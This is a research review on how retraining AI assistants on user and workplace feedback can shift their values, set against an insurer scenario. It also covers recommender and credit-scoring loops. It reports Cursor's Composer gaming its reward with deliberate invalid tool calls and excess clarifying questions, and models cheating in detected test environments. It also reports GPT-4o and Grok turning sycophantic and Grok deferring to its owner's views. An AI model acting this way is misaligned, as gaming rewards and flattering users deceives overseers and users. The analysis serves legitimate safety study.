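There appears to be no published experiment in which an assistant receives the same mistaken request from a manager and from a junior employee, with all else equal. The closest is a simulated company by Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, where AI agents investigate the cause of an incident and another agent, playing a colleague, wrongly blames a vendor.

Across ten models, the investigator agents published reports blaming the vendor in 20.0% of runs when the colleague was a vice-president with power over them, but in only 1.7% when the colleague was an intern. They opened no evidence in 26 of the 120 runs with the vice-president, compared with 3 of the 120 with the intern. When they opened any evidence, they almost never blamed the vendor, whoever had made the claim. They also rarely published a conclusion that contradicted their private one. The vice-president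 therefore influenced them mostly by making them less likely to check the evidence.

A follow-up with 48 runs varied the colleague's title and their power over the investigator's staffing and performance review separately. Giving the colleague this power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points for both vice-presidents and engineers. The higher title alone lowered it by 8 points. This suggests that models respond to what a person can do to them within the scenario rather than to job titles. But each condition had only 12 runs, and the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Ma and colleagues had chosen two of the three models because they were sensitive to rank in the main experiment.

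Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, simulated conversations between 14 pairs of roles, including manager and employee. The higher-status speaker persuaded the other 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than the lower-status speaker did. But whenever the persuader was the manager, the listener was the employee, so the difference may come from the model playing a subordinate, a role an office assistant usually doesn't have.

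Several other results point away from a general tendency to obey seniority:

- Eight models in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) followed a stated norm in 80–88% of cases, and no more often for an executive mandate than for a casual remark from peers. With conformity that high, rank had little room to make a difference.
- Agents in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) acted on unauthorised requests at similar rates whoever sent them. The rate was 43.5% for a coworker or manager and 47.8% for a friend, but the study grouped coworkers and managers together.
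- In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), claiming to be a lawyer or a supreme court made three of four small models refuse more often.
- Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The user's existing power had no detectable effect within any one type of request. When the researchers pooled the types, models refused powerful users slightly more often.

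A manager's permission can still have a strong effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents followed a rule much less often when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption than when there was no authorisation. This does not show whether a junior colleague's claim would have worked as well. A manager may also be entitled to grant an exemption, in which case accepting it is part of the agent's job.

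There is therefore much stronger evidence that models defer to apparently reliable sources than that they defer to rank. At the insurer, a mistake in an official-looking memo might mislead the assistant more than one in a message signed by a director.

### Susceptibility is not yet drift

None of these experiments trained a model on managers' approval. They show that some models are susceptible to authority, but not that feedback from a hierarchy makes them more so.

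Comparisons between existing models give only indirect evidence about the effect of training. Nguyen and colleagues found that one instruction-tuned Llama model accepted a false claim backed by several authorities 96% of the time, compared with 61% for its base version. Vijjini and colleagues found no significant difference in deference between models with supervised fine-tuning and related versions with preference training. Neither comparison included models trained on feedback from a workplace hierarchy.

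A direct test could train two copies of an assistant on the same drafts, using team leaders' approvals for one and independent reviewers' approvals for the other. Both copies would then advise a new leader whose opinions were the opposite of the earlier leaders'. If only the first copy changed its advice to suit the new leader, it would have learned to defer.

A model's existing tendency to accept mistakes could still affect how quickly such a change happens. Suppose an assistant starts with the rates from the simulated company, accepting 1.7% of mistakes from a junior colleague and 20% from a manager. With the reward gap and optimisation strength from the earlier five-round example, those rates would rise to 17% for the junior colleague and 75% for the manager. This assumes that staff reward agreement equally strongly in both cases, which nobody has measured.

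## Reports from language models already retrained on use

Several companies have retrained models on the reactions of real users and published accounts of the results. These accounts avoid the main weakness of the laboratory experiments, which relied on simulated people. However, the company usually writes the account itself, changes several things at once and decides which measurements to publish. An admitted failure is still fairly good evidence that such a failure can happen, since a company has little reason to invent one. The accounts do not show how common such failures are, because failures that nobody noticed go unreported.

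### A new model every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer while customers are using it. Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, Cursor could complete 144 rounds in a month, as many as the insurer would complete in twelve years.

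The rounds are fast so that each one trains almost entirely on reactions to the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A monthly log doesn't protect against this, because a long training run soon moves the model away from the version that wrote the letters.

Cursor measured the benefit of Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, an edit that used to survive 80 times in 100 would now survive about 82 times. The company gives no sample size or margin of error. It also bases its training rewards on edits and users' reactions, so the test may partly confirm that training improved what it rewarded.

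Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases of *reward hacking*, raising the training score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. In one, Composer exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, which Composer often has to make to read a file or run a command, for instance. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

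In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but a flaw in the reward function kept it advantageous however often Composer did it. The share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

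A model can learn to avoid corrections by asking questions, as an invented scoring rule shows. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 2 and a question scores 0. The model then does best by asking whenever the chance that the user will keep its edit is below two thirds. If a question loses half a point, that threshold drops to one half. At the insurer, an assistant could avoid corrections by asking for more documents on every difficult claim. The policyholder would wait longer, but nothing in the log would look like an error.

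Composer's clarifying questions look more like value drift than a loss of skill. It could still edit code, but retraining had made it favour avoiding penalties over finishing the job. Cursor corrected this before it could become lasting.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. People trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

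Their own examples don't support this very well. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Each clarifying question probably looked reasonable to the person who received it. The pattern was visible only in the overall editing rate, which Cursor's staff could see but individual users could not.

The argument holds when users notice a failure and the training system records their reaction. A developer sees at once that a program won't run, but may keep code with a security flaw for years. That code would count as an edit that persisted. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the booking users could not see the error message and rewarded the model for hiding it.

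Simulated training can also have better defences against reward hacking than the argument allows. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments on simulated coding tasks. During training, software looked for loopholes that the model was exploiting and repaired them. Reward hacking fell from 36.9% to 0.06%. On tasks outside the training data, the share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The method left the rewards for detected exploits unchanged, because punishing them could have encouraged the model to hide its cheating. Developers also sometimes notice cheating in simulations. Cursor reports finding unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used for a later model, Composer 2.5.

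Training on live data has an advantage that simulations struggle to match, because the model has no artificial environment to detect. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is in an artificial environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward. A model trained on real work still has an incentive to cheat.

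Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring its method much closer to the insurer's. At present, feedback from other customers dilutes the effect of any one customer's habits. Suppose 2% of users work for a company with tight deadlines and reward code that skips the tests. They supply 2% of the feedback for a shared model, but would supply all of it for a model of their own. The specialised model would therefore lose the protection that dilution gives. That protection is only partial, since the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat a vulnerable 2% of its users differently.

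Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback should help correct faults that users can see in the result, but not refusals that would be overturned on appeal.

### The thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

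The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

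Harmless-looking changes can add up in this way even if each is tested correctly on its own. Suppose the main reward scores correcting the user 0.5 higher than agreeing, and two new signals each score agreeing 0.3 higher than correcting. Adding either signal alone leaves correction ahead by 0.2, but adding both puts agreement ahead by 0.1.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required before a release tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the model's training had also rewarded thumbs-ups. Because flattery can raise both the training reward and the test results, the A/B test was a poor check on the model.

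Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were partly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers. Willison (2025) was also surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for a couple of years but appeared to be using them in this way for the first time.

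By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with traits such as deception or personality block a release even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try new versions first.

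OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. The update was also a single one that lasted a few days, so it is evidence about how approval can change a model, but not a case of value drift.

An insurer might take longer to notice the same change. OpenAI heard from ChatGPT's public users within days, but handlers who enjoy an agreeable assistant have no reason to complain, and policyholders see only the final letter. If the insurer restored an old version, the faulty version's letters would stay in its log unless someone removed them.

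### Grok and the opinions of its owner

GPT-4o became too agreeable towards its users. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, deferred to Musk, who was not part of the conversation. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that in July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched online for Musk's position before giving an opinion.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched Musk's posts on the social network X during its visible reasoning, then answered "Israel". The system prompt had no instruction to consult Musk, and it included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and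 so searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. When asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long answer with arguments from both sides.

xAI's explanation on 15 July was similar. The company added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, xAI had said that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This suggests that the company did not expect the prompt alone to solve the problem.

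None of these accounts mentions training on Musk's approval. A model with a search tool can look up its owner's opinions and follow them even if nobody has retrained it on the owner's feedback. The insurer's assistant could do the same with a director's memos. To attribute this to retraining, the insurer would have to show that a retrained version followed the memos more often than the previous version when both had access to the same documents.

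A model can also find its own past outputs through search, without any retraining. In another example Willison reproduces, Grok searched for its earlier statements about the conflict and answered "Palestine". According to xAI, when users asked Grok for its surname, it found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It described him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and said it would have picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 American football draft. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to manipulate the model. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* pointed out that some of the questions were straightforward and that the praise came within days of Grok 4.1's release. The update may therefore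 have caused the praise, but xAI did not answer Engadget's questions.

The evidence about how Grok 4.1 treated its users is firmer. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test that paired factual questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. The sycophancy rate was 0.07 for Grok 4, 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, and 0.23 for the version that answers directly. Dishonesty under pressure also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 for the reasoning version and 0.46 for the direct one. Yet people preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons on real users' prompts, according to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*. As with GPT-4o, users' preferences did not reveal the increase in sycophancy.

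The increase may have had little to do with users' reactions. xAI used reinforcement learning to improve Grok's style and personality. Other AI models scored many of the answers, and human feedback was only one of several sources of reward. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* says that xAI may collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that the company did not directly explain their role in training.

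Grok has since been trained on data from people at work. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and Grok 4.6 received extra training on anonymised records of how people use Cursor. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that sycophancy rose from 0.01% in Grok 4.5 to 0.04% in Grok 4.6, and dishonesty from 0.67% to 1.90%. These tests differ from those for Grok 4.1, and much else changed in the training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the Cursor data. Because models almost never fail the sycophancy test, it would also be insensitive to a modest change.

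### Google's in-house model

Google has published the strongest evidence that training a model on a company's own work can be useful. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini adapted for the company's programmers. Most of the additional training used about a trillion tokens of internal material, including code, code reviews, documentation and records of how engineers work. A later round of supervised fine-tuning included logs of developers accepting, rejecting or rewriting the model's suggestions. Experts reviewed these logs by hand before training.

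In September 2025, Google ran a blind test with 29,000 developers. It randomly gave them either the adapted model or an ordinary Gemini and compared the two groups over seven working days:

| Measure | Adapted model compared with ordinary Gemini |
|---|---|
| Average iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Suggested blocks of code that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Submitted code changes that used the assistant | +11–14% |
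| Accepted code that survived into the final submission | +16.8% |

This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the groups were large and the models were assigned at random. Code survival is also a stronger measure than acceptance, because Google's automated tests and reviews by other engineers can catch bad suggestions after the first developer has accepted them. By contrast, a refusal letter at the insurer gets at most a quick look from a team leader.

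Some of the difference may be due to developers' familiarity with the adapted model. Developers in the comparison group complained of a drop in quality, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get the adapted model back. They had evidently used it before and may have written their requests in ways that suited it.

The experiment also compared two complete models, so it can't separate the effect of operator feedback from that of a trillion tokens of internal material. An insurer that has only a log of edited letters has no reason to expect gains this large.

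Kini and colleagues checked whether the model had lost abilities. In their first attempt, they continued training from the finished base model, and its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. Starting from an earlier checkpoint and mixing in some of Gemini's original training data brought the score back up to 12.0%. The final model scored slightly higher than ordinary Gemini on a test of abstract puzzles, but 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

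These reports describe no tests of refusals, honesty or sycophancy. A programming model whose values had changed might stop warning about a privacy problem, or agree to bypass a security check when a senior engineer asks. If reviewers also miss the problem, the code is kept and the model's change looks like an improvement.

Google's later models may also have to learn from a codebase that earlier models helped to write. AI now writes at least the first draft of more than 75% of the company's code. Kini and colleagues studied only records of human work, but such records become harder to separate from a model's contributions as that share grows. In the retraining formulas, ρ could be high even if every developer reviewed the code carefully.

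Their evaluation covers one adapted model over seven working days. Cognition, which makes coding agents, describes something closer to repeated retraining on staff feedback. The company trained several models in succession and had its staff use them at work. Staff complained that one version kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The engineers realised that the model had no efficient tool for doing so, added one and retrained the model.

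People interpreted the complaint and found its cause before it affected the training. An automatic loop might have given those bug reports a low score, which could have taught the model to report fewer bugs, including real ones. Cognition describes how useful its staff found the feedback, but not how the model's honesty, refusals or deference changed between versions. No company appears to have published a record of these changes for an in-house model over many rounds of retraining.

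## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts people see, and platforms have retrained them on users' reactions for many years. Researchers have studied these feedback loops in large field experiments as well as simulations. Drift in a recommender means a lasting change in what it shows, since it does not refuse requests or express opinions. This corresponds to only one part of value drift, a change in what a model prioritises.

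### Why unseen alternatives get no feedback

A recommender ranks items for each user and shows the highest-ranked ones. Users can click only on what they see, and the platform trains the next version on their clicks. An item that the system rarely shows therefore collects few clicks, even if people would have liked it.

Suppose a streaming service shows one film to 900 people and another to 100, and half of each audience watches. The log contains 450 views of the first film and 50 of the second. A system that counts views will rank the first film much higher, although people liked both equally. Dividing views by showings corrects this, but it can't be done for a film the service never showed.

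When a handler keeps a letter with one sentence on appeals, the log does not show whether they would also have kept one with four, just as a click does not show whether the user would have clicked on something else. Whether the bias then grows depends partly on how the assistant picks its wording. Suppose it gives the short ending a probability of 80%, and handlers keep every letter. If it writes short endings in 80% of letters, training on accepted letters leaves the share at 80%. If it always writes the likelier ending, every letter in the log will have the short ending, and so will the next version's letters. Recommenders usually work the second way, showing whatever ranks highest.

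### What happens in simulations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a simulation of 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item per round from a stock that grew by ten items a round. Users could judge most of an item's value for themselves, but they were more likely to choose items near the top of the list. The simulation compared four common types of recommender with a random ranking and an ideal ranking based on users' true tastes.

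Each recommender was trained either a single time, after 50 rounds, or repeatedly, in every round after the first ten. The measure of how alike users became was the number of items both users in a similar pair had chosen, divided by the number at least one of them had chosen. With a single training, this overlap rose slightly above the level under the ideal recommender and then fell back. With repeated training it kept rising, and users got no corresponding benefit. Users whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's tended to benefit least from the recommendations.

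The users' tastes never changed, so their behaviour converged only because of what the system showed them and learned from. At the insurer, handlers' letters could become more alike in the same way, even if the handlers still disagreed as much as before about what makes a good letter.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained three recommenders, let simulated users pick from the recommendations, and added the picks to the data. The recommendations shifted towards films that were more popular on average, and covered less of the catalogue.

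Women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, were affected more than men. The mix of genres in their profiles moved further from where it had started, towards the average of the original population, which men dominated. At the insurer, the assistant's drafts for a small team handling unusual claims could likewise drift towards the habits of the largest team.

However, these simulated users chose films only by their position in the list and could not reject a film they disliked, so their profiles could only follow the recommendations. They are a fair model of a handler only if the handler approves letters without reading them. Mansoury and colleagues also point out that the simulation changed the system's record of people's tastes, not the tastes themselves.

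Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, also let users' tastes change. Their simulated user saw five of 100 items at a time. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it slightly, and passing over it changed that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. They call interest "degenerate" if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions when the system keeps showing an item whose appeal reinforces itself; the recommender then controls only how fast it happens.

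After 5,000 steps, four of the five recommenders tested had narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user did this faster than two that were still learning and sometimes tried unfamiliar items. Random recommendations caused the slowest narrowing. The result depends on the assumption that exposure reinforces interest without limit, which may be wrong for a handler with a professional idea of what a refusal letter should contain.

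Newer simulations give conflicting results on whether individuals' choices become more varied. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop with periodic retraining. In its simulations, each customer bought a wider range of products while total demand concentrated on fewer of them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also models periodic retraining, but reports that when people follow recommendations at a fixed rate, individual variety shrinks over time in every recommender and dataset. An insurer could not use either result to predict whether a given handler's letters would become more or less varied.

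### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

The field study closest to a retraining loop began as a public health campaign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a one-week experiment in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day.

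Night-time use rose by 14.75% in the treated group that week, and total use by 2.18%. After the boost ended, total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos among the treated group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that already appealed to fans of celebrity content tended to gain the most.

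Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and so got too little feedback to correct the mistake. The campaign produced that feedback, and the system learned from it. If so, a small change in what people see can have lasting effects when it produces evidence about something the system seldom tries.

The experiment had no group whose recommender stayed frozen, so new habits may explain part of the effect. People who got used to staying up late would watch more at night even if the recommender had learned nothing, and late-night viewing might involve more games anyway. Luo and colleagues favour the learning explanation because the changes spread across many categories and outlasted the boost.

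Keeping one group on an older system would help separate these explanations. Netflix, where recommendations account for 80% of viewing hours, periodically does this with a small share of its members, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). But the comparison can mislead if both systems learn from the same pool of data, a problem that *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls "symbiosis bias". For example, if an insurer gave two teams different assistants but trained both on one combined log, each assistant would pick up the other team's habits.

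The campaign's failure also suggests that well-meant reminders at work could backfire. For example, the insurer's compliance staff might add a full appeals section to a tenth of all drafts for a week. If hurried handlers deleted it, the log would gain hundreds of edits that remove appeals sections. Retraining on those edits could make the assistant less likely to mention appeals than it was before the reminders.

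Removing an algorithm does not necessarily undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week field experiment on X that randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. One reason was that people kept following conservative activist accounts they had started following on the algorithmic feed. Similarly, handlers who save an assistant's phrases as templates could keep adding those phrases to the log after the insurer has restored an older model.

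### How far ranking changes what people choose

The easiest way to measure how ranking influences clicks is to change the order of results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months. Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when the extension swapped it with the third.

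In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned only from which result got the most clicks, those clicks could therefore support almost any order it had chosen, which makes these rankings close to performatively stable. But the clicks also contained information about quality, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they replaced it.

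Other evidence gives more weight to people's own preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that at Netflix, matching titles to the right viewers explained seven times as much of the differences in consumption as exposure alone did. Under matrix factorisation, an older method of predicting tastes from patterns in past choices, the two mattered almost equally. Chaney and colleagues included matrix factorisation among the recommenders they simulated, so their results may overstate the effect of exposure on a more advanced platform.

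Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked whether YouTube leads people to more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. They took 125 real viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right content, and created four bots for each. All four watched the same 60 videos. One then continued with the videos the person had actually watched, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules.

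The bots that followed the recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, and YouTube's sidebar recommendations adjusted within about 30 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history.

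These results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. The viewing histories may also partly reflect earlier recommendations, not just what people would have chosen without them. The more important limitation for retraining is that the bots tested how YouTube responds to one person's recent history, not how millions of clicks change the system for everyone. The quick recovery may therefore not happen in an office. If a handler went back to writing full appeals sections, the assistant would not adjust after 30 letters unless the insurer retrained it.

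The search and YouTube findings are compatible if ranking mostly affects choices between options that people find about equally good. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found a larger effect for searches with more candidate results, perhaps because those results differed less in relevance, although they do not treat this as a causal finding. If ranking works this way, an assistant would have the most influence over wording that handlers don't care much about, and the least over a conclusion they know to be wrong.

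### What people click on and what they say they want

People's choices may not reflect what they value, even when ranking has not influenced those choices. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked users which kinds of tweets they wanted to see.

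Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. In Twitter's own experiments, however, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so the measure the company could easily collect had improved.

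The study covers one moment, so it shows what clicks reward but not how the gap changes over repeated training. The bias may also run in a different direction at work. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with more palatable ones. At the insurer, a handler who disagrees with a draft has more work to do, so acceptance is more likely to reward agreement. In both settings, an easily recorded reaction stands in for a considered judgement.

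Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, which reduced anger and hostility. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer tweets hostile to the reader's own side, and the new ranking also showed fewer tweets from the other side. If handlers behave similarly, replacing edits with careful ratings could reduce the effects of haste but preserve their preference for drafts that agree with them.

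### Exploration as a remedy

Platforms can learn about neglected items through *exploration*, deliberately showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), researchers removed exploration from part of a live platform's traffic for four weeks. Fewer users had satisfying visits, judging by a model of their survey answers, and the harm grew over time, so a short test would have underestimated the value of exploration.

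A recommender system can explore without showing people many poor recommendations. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) describes a live experiment with a better method of choosing which users should see a new item. The platform found more items worth recommending while showing fewer exploratory items, and user satisfaction improved.

When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the choices of a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly, those interests became extreme faster, because the system came across items with a stronger self-reinforcing appeal. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the process. Exploration worked best with a steady supply of new items, so that the system did not keep returning to the same ones.

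An insurer could explore by sometimes showing handlers a draft from an older version of the assistant, or one with a fuller appeals section. Handlers would still review these letters before sending them, and the log would include their reactions to wording that the current assistant rarely produces. This should reduce ρ, the assistant's influence on its next data in the retraining formula. If ρ fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the bias towards short endings would level off at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

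It would not fall to zero, because the handlers' own preference for short endings (s = 0.1) would remain. Exploration can reveal that people like something the system has neglected, but it cannot make them reward what a policyholder needs. In the bedtime campaign, for example, viewers enjoyed the opposite of what their sleep required, so more evidence about what they enjoyed would not have helped.

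Weighting instead uses the existing log, giving more weight to choices that the old system made unlikely, much as dividing views by showings corrected the film rankings. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, weighting made users' behaviour less uniform and more valuable to them. A language model assigns a probability to every draft it writes, so an insurer could record that probability and use it in the same way. But weighting cannot recover reactions to drafts the assistant never produced.

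### How operators differ from platform users

None of these field experiments involved employees correcting a shared assistant. Four differences affect how well the results apply to that setting, and their effects, described below, are inferred rather than measured.

The loop should be stronger when there are few operators. On a large platform, individual quirks mostly cancel out, and personalisation keeps many of them within one user's own feed. At the insurer, every handler's edits can change everyone's drafts. Suppose each of 20 handlers is equally likely to prefer short or long endings. In about a quarter of such offices, at least 13 of the 20 would share a preference by chance, and it would be a stable signal in the retraining data for as long as they stayed. With 1,000 handlers, a split that lopsided would almost never happen. Even on large platforms, a few people can have too much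 influence, which is why researchers at Northwestern University (2026) tested a feed that gave less prominence to "super-posters".

Sharing a team leader should strengthen the feedback loop further, because it gives handlers a common reason to prefer certain drafts, whereas platform users click for many different reasons. But if the leader insists on clear appeals sections, the assistant will also learn to write them faster than it would from people with unrelated aims.

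Editing should weaken the loop, because a handler can add a missing paragraph to a letter, whereas a viewer cannot add a scene to a film. How much it helps depends on whether handlers have the time and inclination to add things. If they mostly delete, their edits still make the log less dependent on the assistant, but also record their preference for brevity more precisely than clicks could.

Paying people to use the tool can strengthen or weaken the loop. Someone who dislikes a video app can leave, and the platform will notice the lost viewing time. A handler who has to use the assistant will keep producing accepted drafts even if they think it is getting worse, which removes that warning and should strengthen the loop. Unlike viewers, handlers are also paid to get claims right, which gives them a reason to correct bad drafts. The strengthening effect probably dominates where the insurer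 counts only letters cleared. Being paid could instead weaken the loop where a handler has to answer for a refusal that fails on appeal.

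## Evidence from credit scoring and hospital prediction

Banks and hospitals resemble the insurer's office more closely than a video platform does. A loan officer or doctor uses a model's output when making a decision, and the record of that decision may train the next version. These models predict risks instead of writing letters, so drift here means a change in whom a model approves or flags. The records often include what happened afterwards, so researchers can check staff decisions against outcomes, which office documents rarely allow.

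### The loans a bank never made

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose it approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%:

| Applicant | Predicted chance of repaying | Decision | What the applicant would do with a loan | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Approve | Repay | Repaid |
| B | 90% | Approve | Repay | Repaid |
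| C | 85% | Approve | Default | Defaulted |
| D | 70% | Reject | Repay | Nothing |
| E | 65% | Reject | Repay | Nothing |
| F | 50% | Reject | Default | Nothing |

The records show one mistake in three decisions, but the model made three in six, because D and E would have repaid. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), which gives bail and hiring as further examples. An employer, for instance, never gets a performance record for a candidate it rejected.

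Cases with no recorded outcome can far outnumber those with one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lender, with 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. The rejected applications, about 86% of the total, have no repayment record.

### Retraining that looks like progress

In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank that keeps retraining on its own clients. They used three real datasets, from Taiwan, China and the United States, and began each run with a random group of clients. In every later round, the latest model assessed a new random sample, and the bank added only the approved applicants to its training data. For comparison, an "oracle" model learned from everyone in the sample.

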